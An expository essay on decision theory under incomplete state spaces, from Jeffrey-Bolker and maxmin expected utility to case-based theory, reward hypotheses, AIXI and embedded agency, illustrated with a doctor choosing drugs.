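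Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, states the resulting theorem that, if the algebra is rich enough, there is a probability P and a signed measure v such that the agent ranks propositions by v/P. But the ranking doesn't determine P and v as tightly as Savage's does. Suppose the doctor thinks a patient has an even chance of recovery, and gives recovery a utility of 1 and the alternative −1. Without changing the ranking, we can multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + U/2, where U is its utility, and divide its utility by the same number. We can also use 1 − U/2 instead. The table shows the results.

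| | P(recovery) | U(recovery) | P(no recovery) | U(no recovery) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Using 1 + U/2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Using 1 − U/2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | −0.67 |

If every more detailed proposition originally has a utility between −2 and 2, all three rows produce the same preferences. So even if we knew all the doctor's preferences, we couldn't tell whether she thinks the patient will probably recover.

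One remedy is to assume that utilities have no upper or lower limit, which rules out these transformations, but Mongin and Baccelli find this assumption artificial. Joyce instead adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how probable the agent thinks they are. This ranking is useful because two probability functions that order all the propositions of an infinite domain in the same way must be identical (cited in Steele and Stefánsson 2020, *Notes to Decision Theory*). But Joyce's approach gives up the aim, which Savage shared, of deriving beliefs from preferences alone.

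### Richness and austerity

Savage gets his unique probabilities by requiring people to rank gambles that no one could offer them. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a 2025 post by Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein, argues that unique probabilities don't justify this requirement for an agent who sees herself as part of the world. It proposes two tests for a model of such an agent. *Richness* requires the model to include every proposition she can think of, including propositions about herself. *Austerity* requires it to leave out whatever she thinks is impossible.

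They argue that Savage's theory fails both. His agent assigns probabilities to states but not to her own acts, so the doctor's model can't contain her belief that she will probably prescribe drug A. The theory fails austerity because it counts every function from states to outcomes as an act. Jeffrey's example is a gamble that brings nuclear war if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. To take this gamble seriously, a person would have to change her beliefs about what causes wars and weather, so her preference would no longer measure her original beliefs. The *Bolker objection* is that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events or lotteries they think cannot occur.

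Jeffrey's algebra contains "war or fine weather", but it need not contain a proposition in which a coin toss causes either one. Its propositions can also be about the agent, which some philosophers dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention Isaac Levi's objection that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense. They also mention replies by Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who think that deliberation often needs such probabilities.

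Herrmann himself objects that the framework still doesn't fully pass the richness test, because it doesn't represent how the doctor works out which propositions she can make true. Somebody outside the model has to supply her options. He suggests inferring them from her beliefs. Roughly, if learning something that makes prescribing drug A more desirable also makes her think she is more likely to prescribe it, then she takes herself to control whether she prescribes it.

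Austerity also has a drawback, because every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one must have a positive probability. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A, which averaging forbids whenever she prefers A to B. Bolker defends this requirement on the grounds that a person can leave out whatever she gives probability zero. Broome observes that when several people share one algebra, they must all give probability zero to the same things. Mongin and Baccelli call the ban on zero probabilities "unpalatable", because game theory and theories of choice over time need events of probability zero.

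Austerity also makes it hard to distinguish ruling something out from being unaware of it. The proposition "drug B deafens the patient" is missing from the doctor's ranking whether she is certain that drug B never causes deafness or has never considered the possibility.

### A button to push some day

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski uses the framework to argue against a view he calls *reductive utility*. According to this view, an agent's beliefs are about which complete physical configuration of the universe is real, and her utility function gives each configuration a number that a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy.

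The last condition rules out some simple preferences. For example, suppose you get a utility of 10 for pushing a button, on any day you like, and −10 if you never push it. Each possible history can be written as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day you push the button and 0 on the other days. No program can read every such string and print your utility to within 1. Given all zeros, it would have to stop after some number of digits, say a million, and print roughly −10. But it would then print the same answer for a history in which you push the button on the following day, where the right answer is 10.

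Demski's solution is to assign utility to events, such as pushing the button at some point, instead of to whole histories. If p is your probability that you will ever push the button, your expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Suppose you start with a probability of 1/2 that you never push it, 1/4 that you push it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. If you haven't pushed it after one day, p falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and your expected utility falls from 0 to about −3.3. After two days, p is 1/5 and your expected utility is −6. You can calculate these values without inspecting an infinite future, and since pushing the button is worth 10, you should push it immediately.

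An agent can have beliefs and preferences about tables and chairs without first working out what they are made of. In Jeffrey's framework, a complete world would be a proposition that settles every question, and no such proposition has to exist.

A reviewer of the post agrees that tying utility to physics is a mistake, because an agent would have to rebuild her utility function whenever physics changed. But the reviewer thinks Jeffrey and Bolker offer "some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms her propositions and how she revises their desirability when she observes something, and prove that such agents behave well. The reviewer adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a different theory of agents, addresses the problem without giving up utility functions.

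The reviewer also changes the button example so that Demski's solution fails. Somebody picks a computer program at random on the first day, and you push the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. You can easily simulate what happens on any given day. But p is now the probability that a random program ever halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. Your expected utility, 20p − 10, is therefore no easier to calculate than the original utility function. Replacing worlds with events helps with computation only if the agent's beliefs are simple enough.

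Demski prefers to build on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. But he admits that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent could put off pushing the button forever while always expecting to push it eventually. In a later comment, he says he set up a "false dichotomy for illustration", since someone can believe in complete worlds without requiring utility to be computable. Herrmann agrees that worlds and events are closer than they look, because one can recover a utility function on worlds from Jeffrey's theory.

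### An infinitely detailed list

Bolker's theorem requires the algebra to be *complete* and *atomless*. It is complete if, for any collection of its propositions, even an infinite one, it also contains the proposition that at least one of them is true. It is atomless if every proposition except the impossible one can be split into more detailed ones. A proposition describing a complete world can't be split, so the algebra can't contain one.

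The doctor therefore never has to describe a world completely, but she must always be able to add more detail. Mongin and Baccelli say that these two conditions leave essentially one possible algebra. Strictly, this also requires that some countable list of propositions can approximate all the others. The algebra has the same structure as the measurable parts of a line, if we ignore differences of zero length. Versions of the theorem for finite algebras exist, but they have no uniqueness result.

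Her algebra could be atomless and still omit the one side effect that should change her choice. She could split "the patient is cured" according to whether a coin lands heads, split it again by a second toss, and continue forever without forming a proposition about his hearing.

One common defence is that the doctor does not need actual opinions about all these propositions. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* reports that most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be *coherently extendible*, which means she may leave most propositions unranked as long as she could rank the rest without breaking the axioms. This makes the theory much less demanding, but the propositions she would rank still belong to a given algebra.

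So the framework relaxes the completeness half of Savage's assumption. The doctor can value "the patient is cured" directly, without listing the fully described states and outcomes it covers. The framework keeps the stability half, because the theorem is about one ranking of one fixed set of propositions. Suppose the doctor values "the patient is cured" at 1, then learns that one in eight cured patients goes deaf, and she values being cured but deaf at 0.4. If a full cure is worth 1, the value of "cured" falls to 0.925. If "cured" is still worth 1, a full cure must be worth about 1.09. Both revisions satisfy the averaging formula, so the formula doesn't determine which value she should change.

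Bradley builds his theory on Jeffrey's because it requires less of people when they set up a decision problem. But he holds that Bayesian decision theory applies only when agents are aware of all their options and of every possibility relevant to evaluating them, and he doesn't claim that Jeffrey's theory deals with discoveries. In a separate part of his book, he considers what agents should do when they lack this awareness.

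## How can an agent choose when it cannot list the states?

Savage's doctor needs a list of states and a single probability for each event. Drechsler points out that either requirement can fail without the other. Under *ambiguity*, an agent has the list but can't settle on one probability for each event. Under what Drechsler calls state space uncertainty, something can happen that isn't on the list. Some economists have relaxed the requirement of a single probability but kept the list, while others have tried to do without a given list.

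### Assuming the worst probabilities

Suppose an urn contains 10 red balls and 20 others, which are black or white in an unknown proportion. You win a prize if the next ball has the colour you bet on. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg suggested that people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or white" than on "red or white". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because if red is more probable than black, "red or white" is more probable than "black or white". The choices also violate Savage's P2, because within each pair the two bets have the same result if the ball is white.

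In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that permits both choices, *maxmin expected utility*. The agent has a set C of probability distributions instead of just one. She calculates an act's expected utility under each distribution and ranks acts by the lowest result:

score(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

If winning counts as 1 and losing as 0, a bet on red scores 1/3. The probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so a bet on black scores 0. "Red or white" scores 1/3, and "black or white" scores 2/3 because its probability is known.

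Now suppose the reports on drug B disagree, giving cure rates from 75% to 90%, and the drug harms every patient it doesn't cure. Drug B scores 0.75, its lowest reported cure rate. The doctor knows drug A's odds, which give it a score of 0.81, so she prescribes A. If she had used the midpoint of B's range, 82.5%, she would have prescribed B.

The maxmin rule violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Betting on black and betting on white each score 0. If you toss a fair coin to decide which to bet on, your chance of winning is half of two-thirds, or one-third, however many balls are black. The coin toss hedges one bet with the other, but under independence a mixture of two equally good bets is no better than either. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when the act mixed with each of the two being compared has the same result in every state, since such an act can't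 hedge anything. They add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. With completeness, transitivity, continuity and the condition that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, these axioms hold exactly when the agent follows the maxmin rule. The set C is unique unless she is indifferent between all acts.

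Every distribution in C assigns probabilities to the same given states, so a doctor who has never thought of hearing loss can't guard against it by adding more distributions. Her "worst case" is only the worst case on her list. Binmore objects that an agent who fails to settle on one set of probabilities has no reason to end up with a well-defined set of candidates. He also questions how much people dislike unknown odds. In a 2012 experiment, he and two colleagues found very little such dislike when they gave participants as little reason as possible to suspect a rigged draw. In another experiment, asking participants whether they trusted the experimenter increased their dislike of unknown odds.

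### The day after a surprise

In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, Binmore (2015) proposes a rule for an agent whose model worked well until something happened that she had never considered. She has added the new distinctions to her model but has no evidence yet about how probable they are.

In his example, a blind anthropologist from Mars listens at a roulette table where people bet only on low numbers or on high ones. She gives each a probability of 1/2. Then a newcomer starts betting on odd and even, so she has to consider events such as "odd and low". This event lies inside "low", so its probability can't be above 1/2. Her old events don't give it any minimum above 0. In general, an event's *upper probability* is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it, and its *lower probability* is that of the largest old event inside it. Binmore combines them:

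value(E) = (1 − α) × lower probability + α × upper probability

He argues that α should be 1/2, so "odd and low" gets 1/4.

Recall drug D (0.7 cure, 0.2 no change, 0.1 harm), which scored 0.84 against drug A's 0.81. The doctor now hears that D leaves some of the patients it cures deaf, but not how many. "Cured but deaf" has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.7, so it gets 0.35, and so does a full cure. If being cured but deaf has a utility of 0.4, drug D scores

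0.35 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.63

and she switches to drug A. Reverse Bayesianism would have left the split to her judgement. Binmore's rule makes the split for her, but crudely. She has only heard that deafness is possible, and the rule treats it as though half the cured patients suffered it. If she knew that its probability was below 0.05, she would stay with drug D. Binmore calls the resulting score *expectant utility*, to suggest a temporary expedient until better information arrives.

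His argument for equal weights uses coin tosses. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the Martian wins if the number is odd and the first coin lands heads, or if the number is even and the second coin lands heads. Her chance is 1/2 either way, so the bet should be worth 1/2. But she is sure to win only if both coins land heads, and sure to lose only if both land tails. So the lower probability is 1/4 and the upper probability is 3/4, and only equal weights give 1/2. This argument doesn't count against maxmin, because the bet has a probability of 1/2 under every distribution in the set, so its minimum is also 1/2.

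Binmore keeps a version of the sure-thing principle but gives up the assumption that merging two events with the same prize leaves a gamble unchanged. Savage's theory builds in that assumption by treating acts as functions from states to outcomes. Suppose deafness and permanent dizziness are both possible after a cure by drug D, and each has a utility of 0.4. If the doctor lists them as one event, "cured with a side effect", drug D scores 0.63 as before. If she lists them separately, we can replace each side effect with its own draw, which gives a full cure with probability 0.4 and harm otherwise. Both draws give a full cure with probability 0.16, and then the whole of the old event "cured" counts, at 0.7. Otherwise only part of it counts, and any part has the value 0.35. The cured patients then contribute 0.16 × 0.7 + 0.84 × 0.35 = 0.406 instead of 0.49, and drug D's score drops to about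 0.55.

So the score depends on how finely she describes the same side effects. Binmore defends this by arguing that after a surprise she will also be unsure what the prizes are worth, so the two descriptions may not represent the same gamble. But the values can also fail to be probabilities. If the Martian listed all 36 numbers, each would get 1/4, for a total of 9 instead of 1.

### Judging by past cases

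*A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, a book by Gilboa and Schmeidler, argues that states are sometimes an unnatural way to describe a choice. Its example is a couple hiring a nanny. A candidate might be negligent or dishonest, might be good with children but not with the house, or might leave at short notice. Each state would have to specify how every candidate would perform on every measure. Five candidates and three yes-or-no measures give 32,768 states, and the couple may still have missed a measure that matters. In practice they ask for references, which describe how each candidate did in other households. The book quotes David Hume on this kind of reasoning from similar cases: "From causes which appear similar we expect similar effects."

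Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, turn this into a formula. The agent remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem, the act she chose and the result. An act's score is

score(a) = Σ similarity(past problem, present problem) × u(result)

where the sum includes only the cases in which she chose a. Suppose the doctor has a new patient and remembers four earlier ones:

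| Similarity to the new patient | Drug | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | No change |
| 0.5 | A | Cure |
| 0.8 | B | Cure |
| 0.6 | B | Harm |

The zero point of the utility scale matters here, and it is set at her *aspiration level*, the result she considers just acceptable. If that level is 0.6, subtracting it from her usual utilities for harm (0), no change (0.7) and a cure (1) gives −0.6, 0.1 and 0.4. Drug A scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.29, and drug B scores 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.04. A drug she has never prescribed scores 0 because it has no cases. She prescribes A because it has the highest score.

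If her aspiration level is 0.9 instead, drug A scores −0.13 and drug B scores −0.46, so she tries the new drug. The choice of zero is arbitrary in expected utility theory, but it matters here because the drugs' similarity weights add up to different totals. For the same reason, ten barely acceptable results can outweigh two excellent ones.

Case-based theory drops Savage's assumption that acts are functions from states to outcomes, so most of his postulates can't even be stated in it. The book grants that P2 is compelling when acts come in that form, but says it is unclear what P2 requires when no states are given. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) state the theory formally with fixed sets of problems, acts and outcomes, but the agent's calculation uses only the cases in her memory. The doctor therefore needn't list deafness in advance. She has to give it a utility only after a patient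 goes deaf and that result enters her memory, which is too late to inform her choice for that first patient.

She also needs to know which patients are similar. An earlier version of *Case-Based Decision Theory* explains that we can derive similarities, like utilities, from an agent's preferences, but a doctor who wants advice needs the similarities first. If a drug is dangerous for people with a gene she has never heard of, she will count a carrier and a non-carrier as similar, and the carrier's record will mislead her. Her unawareness then affects the similarity measure instead of the list of states.

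In the original theory, a drug's score depends only on its own record, but later versions use more information. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, include the records of similar acts, so a new drug's score can also depend on the record of a related one. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020), in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, combine similarity to past cases with beliefs about general theories.

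### Stopping at good enough

The aspiration level goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and computing power *satisfice*, meaning they search until they find an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Suppose the doctor reads through a handbook of treatments, each of which takes an hour to assess, with an aspiration level of 0.75. The first treatment scores 0.6 and the second 0.78, so she stops and prescribes the second. The ninth might have scored 0.9, but she never has to list or compare the rest. Because she doesn't rank the acceptable treatments, her choice depends on their order in the handbook.

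An orthodox economist can reply that stopping early is optimal once we account for the time spent searching. Suppose an unread treatment is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1, and reading about it takes an hour, which the doctor values at 0.02 on the same scale. If she already has a treatment that scores 0.8, the next one has a 0.2 chance of being better, by 0.1 on average. The expected gain is 0.02, which equals the value of the hour, so she should stop at the first treatment that scores 0.8 or more.

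This reply requires her to know how good the treatments she hasn't read about are likely to be, and the calculation takes time too. Simon's agent can instead raise her standard when good options are easy to find and lower it when they aren't. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) prove in *Case-Based Optimization* that if an agent adjusts her aspirations in a way that is both realistic and ambitious, and faces the same problem often enough, she will almost certainly end up choosing only acts that maximise expected utility. The proof gives less support to satisficing in choices that people make once, such as whether to have an operation. A treatment that seems good enough may also have a side effect the agent hasn't thought of.

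### Programs instead of acts

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, observe that people usually describe an option by how they would carry it out, as in "buy 100 shares of IBM", and not by what it would lead to in every state. They therefore treat options as short computer programs. The agent has some basic actions and some yes-or-no questions about the world, called tests, and she can combine them with "if … then … else". With two drugs and the blood test from earlier, the doctor can write four different programs. Suppose she ranks them as follows, where the last column gives the expected utilities from the earlier example:

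| Rank | Program | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the test is positive then A, else B | 0.87 |
| 2 | A | 0.81 |
| 3 | B | 0.80 |
| 4 | If the test is positive then B, else A | 0.74 |

Blume and colleagues start with only her ranking of the programs, whereas Savage would start with the states and outcomes. Their main axiom, *cancellation*, replaces independence. Programs 1 and 4 together use each drug once if the test is positive and once if it is negative, and so do programs 2 and 3. Under this axiom, if she likes program 1 at least as much as program 3, she must like program 2 at least as much as program 4. If her ranking is complete and satisfies the axiom, the theorem constructs states, outcomes, a probability and a utility function such that she ranks programs by expected utility. In this example, the two states are a positive and a negative test.

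The construction doesn't determine her beliefs. Each program's score is the sum of a number for a positive test (0.07 for drug A, 0 for B) and a number for a negative one (0.74 for A, 0.8 for B). The 0.07 could come from a probability of 0.2 for a positive test and a utility of 0.35 for drug A after one, or from a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 0.14. Savage rules out this ambiguity by requiring an outcome to have the same utility in every state, but here "drug A after a positive test" can be a separate outcome.

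Blume and colleagues make completeness optional, and without it they represent the agent by sets of probabilities and utilities. They also allow her to miss that two descriptions are equivalent. In an experiment by McNeil and others in 1982, participants chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many of 100 patients survive the treatment and how many are alive after five years (90 and 34 for surgery, 100 and 22 for radiation). Others read the same results as deaths (10 and 66 for surgery, 0 and 78 for radiation). Only 18% of those who read about survival preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. "90 live" and "10 die" can be separate tests in a person's language, so she can choose differently under each description and still satisfy the axioms. If she recognises that they are equivalent, she can add this to her theory of the world, and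 cancellation then requires her to treat them alike.

Blume and colleagues drop Savage's assumption that the states and outcomes are given, but they assume a fixed language instead, which they acknowledge is part of the description of the problem. A set of n basic tests can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of answers, so 20 tests can have more than a million. If the doctor's language has no test for deafness, none of the combinations will include deafness.

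*Language-based Decisions* (2021) lets actions be descriptions, such as "bring it about that the patient is cured". The agent interprets this as moving to the closest state in which the patient is cured, and we infer from the agent's choices which states she considers closest. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the approach from single actions to sequences.

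Upper and lower probabilities can arise from translation between people who use different languages. Guerdjikova and colleagues imagine one person who describes oil prices in steps of 10 dollars and another who uses steps of 100 yuan, worth 15 dollars. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between 75 and 105 dollars, which the first person can't express exactly. The largest range she can express within it is 80 to 100 dollars, and the smallest that contains it is 70 to 110 dollars. Her probabilities for these two ranges are the lower and upper probabilities of the original statement. The same could happen to one person whose language changes over time.

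| Rule | What it gives up | What the agent still needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Independence and Savage's P2 | States, outcomes and a set of probability distributions |
| Binmore's rule | The freedom to merge events with the same prize | A revised list of events, and probabilities for the old ones |
| Case-based theory | Acts as functions from states to outcomes | Past cases, a similarity measure and an aspiration level |
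| Satisficing | A ranking of the acceptable options | An aspiration level and a way to search |
| Constructive theory | Given states and outcomes; completeness if desired | Basic actions and a language of tests |

### Would such an agent refuse free information?

Defenders of expected utility object that agents who give up independence don't stick to their plans and sometimes turn down free information. In the urn example, suppose a maxmin agent holds a bet on "red or white", which scores 1/3. She pays a dollar to swap it for a bet on "black or white", which scores 2/3. Somebody then draws a ball and tells her whether it is white. If it is, both bets win and she has wasted her dollar. If it isn't, she updates each distribution in her set. The probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3, so red scores 1/3 and black scores 0. She pays another dollar to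 swap back. Either way, she would have done better to keep her original bet.

If she foresees this, she can refuse to hear whether the ball is white. She can hold a bet that scores 2/3 without the news, but if she hears it, she knows that she will end up winning only if the ball is red or white, which scores 1/3. She would therefore pay to remain ignorant. An expected utility maximiser who can condition on the news never has to pay to avoid it, because she can always ignore it. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein raised objections of this kind in 2009. Nehring (2016) notes that the two seem to doubt the notion of ambiguity itself, as well as models of ambiguity aversion.

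She can choose a plan at the start and keep to it, betting on "black or white" whatever she hears. She then has no reason to refuse the news, but if she hears that the ball isn't white, she must keep what is now a bet on black when she would rather bet on red. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider developed another answer, which is to enlarge the set of distributions until her judgements before and after the news agree. In the urn, this means combining any possible probability of white with any possible probability of red given that the ball isn't white. "Black or white" then scores 0 and "red or white" still scores 1/3, so she bets on "red or white" at the start and has no reason to switch after the news. But the enlarged set includes a distribution in which the ball is certain to be red, although she knows that only 10 of the 30 balls are.

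Each repair has a drawback, so the objection to maxmin is serious in a problem like the urn, where everybody knows the possible colours. In response to the more general charge of irrationality, Gilboa and Schmeidler argue in their book that anyone can satisfy Savage's axioms by picking an arbitrary probability distribution, which few people would call rational. They instead call a choice irrational for someone if she would regret it after seeing an analysis of her problem that contained no new information. Some people would be embarrassed to learn that they had paid two dollars to get their own bet back, and those people should change their rule.

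The objection is weaker when the list of states is incomplete. The guarantee that free information can't hurt an expected utility maximiser assumes that she has already considered everything she might be told. If she learns something she never considered, Binmore's case for thinking again applies, and she may be right to drop her old plan.

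## Can an AI system hold a complete model of its world?

The standard theory of AI agents takes its account of choice from economics, including the assumption of a fixed list of possibilities. Naudé (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* that AI researchers wanted machines to make rational decisions and turned to expected utility theory to define them. The reward and loss functions in AI systems are utility functions under other names. Naudé thinks this approach confines AI to Savage's small worlds, where an agent can always consider the possible consequences before it acts.

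### States and rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The usual model has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A state here is the system's situation at one moment, so it covers less than a state in Savage's sense.

Suppose a program prescribes a drug every week. The patient is either ill or well, the program gets a reward of 1 for each week he is well, and it multiplies the value of everything that starts a week later by 0.9. If a well patient stays well, being well is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. If the drug cures an ill patient in any given week with probability 0.5, the value V of being ill satisfies

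V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V)

so V is about 8.2. The program doesn't need to know the 0.5 in advance, because it can learn it from experience. In this respect reinforcement learning assumes less than von Neumann and Morgenstern did. But it still needs the list of states, and if the drug deafens a patient, this program has no entry for him. A system that reads images or text through a neural network will return a value for any input, but that value may mean little if the input is unlike anything in its training.

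### When can a goal be written as a reward?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what this requires. Its outcomes are *histories*, finite sequences of observations and actions, and the agent ranks lotteries over them. If the ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility u, and we could define the reward for each step as the amount that step adds to u. But this reward might depend on everything that has happened since the start, and calculating it would take a perfect memory.

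Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step. To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Take any two histories A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in value between them to shrink by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on t:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

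(They state it as indifference between two lotteries, so that it refers only to preferences.) Rearranging the equation shows that u(t, then h) − γ(t)u(h) is the same number for every history h. Call that number r(t), and we have

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is a Markov reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

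Some sensible goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a doctor wants the program to change drugs every week to prevent resistance. After a week of drug A she prefers B, and after a week of B she prefers A. Under the axiom, an earlier step can shrink a preference about later steps but never reverse it, so no Markov reward on the week's drug alone expresses her goal. David Abel and colleagues had already proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that such tasks exist, and gave an efficient method for detecting them. In this case, a Markov reward can easily be made to favour a change if the state records last week's drug as well as the patient's condition, but somebody has to know that last week's drug belongs in the state.

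Other goals violate the original axioms. Engineers often want a system to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit, like the doctor who refused any drug with more than a 10% risk of harm. Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

Bowling and colleagues' theorem starts from a finite set of possible observations, so its list of histories is complete in the sense that whatever the agent observes will be on the list. This is a weak kind of completeness, because different outcomes can produce the same history. If the agent's only observations are three boxes on a form, marked "cured", "no change" and "harmed", then a patient whom the drug cures and deafens produces the same history as a full cure. Bowling and colleagues also allow a designer who observes more than the agent to supply the reward, which helps if the designer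 has thought to check the patient's hearing.

### A list of every computable world

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed an ideal agent, AIXI, that considers every environment a computer program could simulate, to avoid leaving out hypotheses. It gives each program a starting probability that halves with each extra binary digit in the program's length, so a 10-digit program gets 1 in 1,024 and a 20-digit program gets about 1 in a million. AIXI updates these probabilities based on what it observes and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

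These starting probabilities limit how much worse AIXI's predictions can be than those of any program it considers. If a program starts with probability w, AIXI gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the program gives it. AIXI's total loss, measured in bits of surprise, can therefore exceed the program's by at most log₂(1/w), however long the sequence gets. For the 20-digit program, this limit is 20 bits.

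Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence as average performance over all these environments, using the same weights. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object that they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Their objection counts against the definition, but not against the guarantee about predictions. That guarantee would hold with any other positive weights, although the allowance for each program would change.

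A worse problem is that AIXI isn't computable. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce another prediction. Since AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable environments, they exclude any world that contains AIXI. If two such agents played rock-paper-scissors, neither would have the other among its hypotheses.

### An agent inside its world

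*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts AIXI with agents that are part of their world. It illustrates the difference with Alexei, who plays a video game, and Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei sees the game through a screen and affects it through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and has to include herself in her model.

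The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how being smaller than its world limits an agent's model of it. The game is an endless grid of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example because the grid can simulate any computer, and therefore any agent that a computer could run. An agent made of 100 cells can be in 2¹⁰⁰ different states. A neighbouring region of 101 cells has twice as many, so the agent can't have a separate state for each of them, let alone for every state of the whole grid.

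An agent that models itself also faces problems that a larger brain wouldn't solve. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and deliberately choose a different route, so no map can be accurate.

In another of their examples, an agent that wants only money can take $5 or $10. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, it must condition on an event of probability zero to evaluate taking the $5, and the formula for conditional probability divides by zero. Suppose instead that the agent reasons by proof, and takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 would leave it better off. Consider the claim "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5, and the claim would be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true when its condition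 is false. Since proving the claim would make it true, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that the claim can be proved, so an agent that searches long enough finds a proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to fail this way. They use the example to show that we lack a good theory of how an agent should reason about actions it won't take.

Emmy also can't assume *realizability*, the condition that the true environment is among the hypotheses she considers. AIXI's guarantee about predictions doesn't need this assumption, but according to Demski and Garrabrant, all existing proofs that its *actions* are good rely on it.

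A defender can reply that an ideal needn't be something we could run. Physicists learn from frictionless planes, and AIXI might teach us about real agents in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant accept that kind of idealisation, but argue that this one removes the problems they want to understand. The defender has a better reply to the argument from size. Emmy's size rules out a model of everything, but not a fully specified model of a particular decision. Such a model can be as small as the doctor's table, though Emmy has no guarantee that she has found one.

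### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Realizability fails, for example, when an agent watches somebody toss a fair coin but allows only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. The agent initially gives them equal probability. Heads is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. If there have been d more heads than tails, the odds are 2ᵈ to 1.

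After 10,000 tosses, the gap between heads and tails is typically about 68, which makes the odds about 300 billion billion to one in favor of one hypothesis over the other. The agent has about a 94% chance of being more than 99% sure of one of them, even though both are false. However far heads gets ahead, tails is certain to catch up eventually, so the odds keep returning to even. In 10,000 tosses, the agent switches from being 99% sure of one hypothesis to being 99% sure of the other about five times on average.

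Someone who knows that the coin is fair can profit from this. Before each toss, she offers the agent a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the coin lands on the side the agent favours. Whenever the agent is confident, it values the ticket at nearly 67 cents and buys it, though the ticket is really worth 50 cents. Over 10,000 tosses the agent loses about $960 on average, even though it always maximises expected utility and conditions correctly on everything it sees. This isn't a money pump, because no single ticket is sure to lose, but the agent loses much more than the doctor with cyclic preferences did, and the axioms don't prevent it.

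The agent keeps switching only because its two hypotheses happen to be equally far from the truth. If they were 1/3 and 0.6 instead, it would settle on 0.6, still sure of something false but with a smaller error. And if it had started with even a 1% chance that the coin was fair, a few hundred tosses would usually have made it nearly certain of the truth.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that the AI researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, represents each hypothesis as a set of probability distributions over sequences of observations, instead of a single distribution. A hypothesis can therefore leave open whatever the agent can't model. For example, an agent can use the hypothesis "every second coin toss lands heads" even if it has no idea about the other tosses. It judges each action by the worst expected result within the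 set, as in maxmin expected utility.

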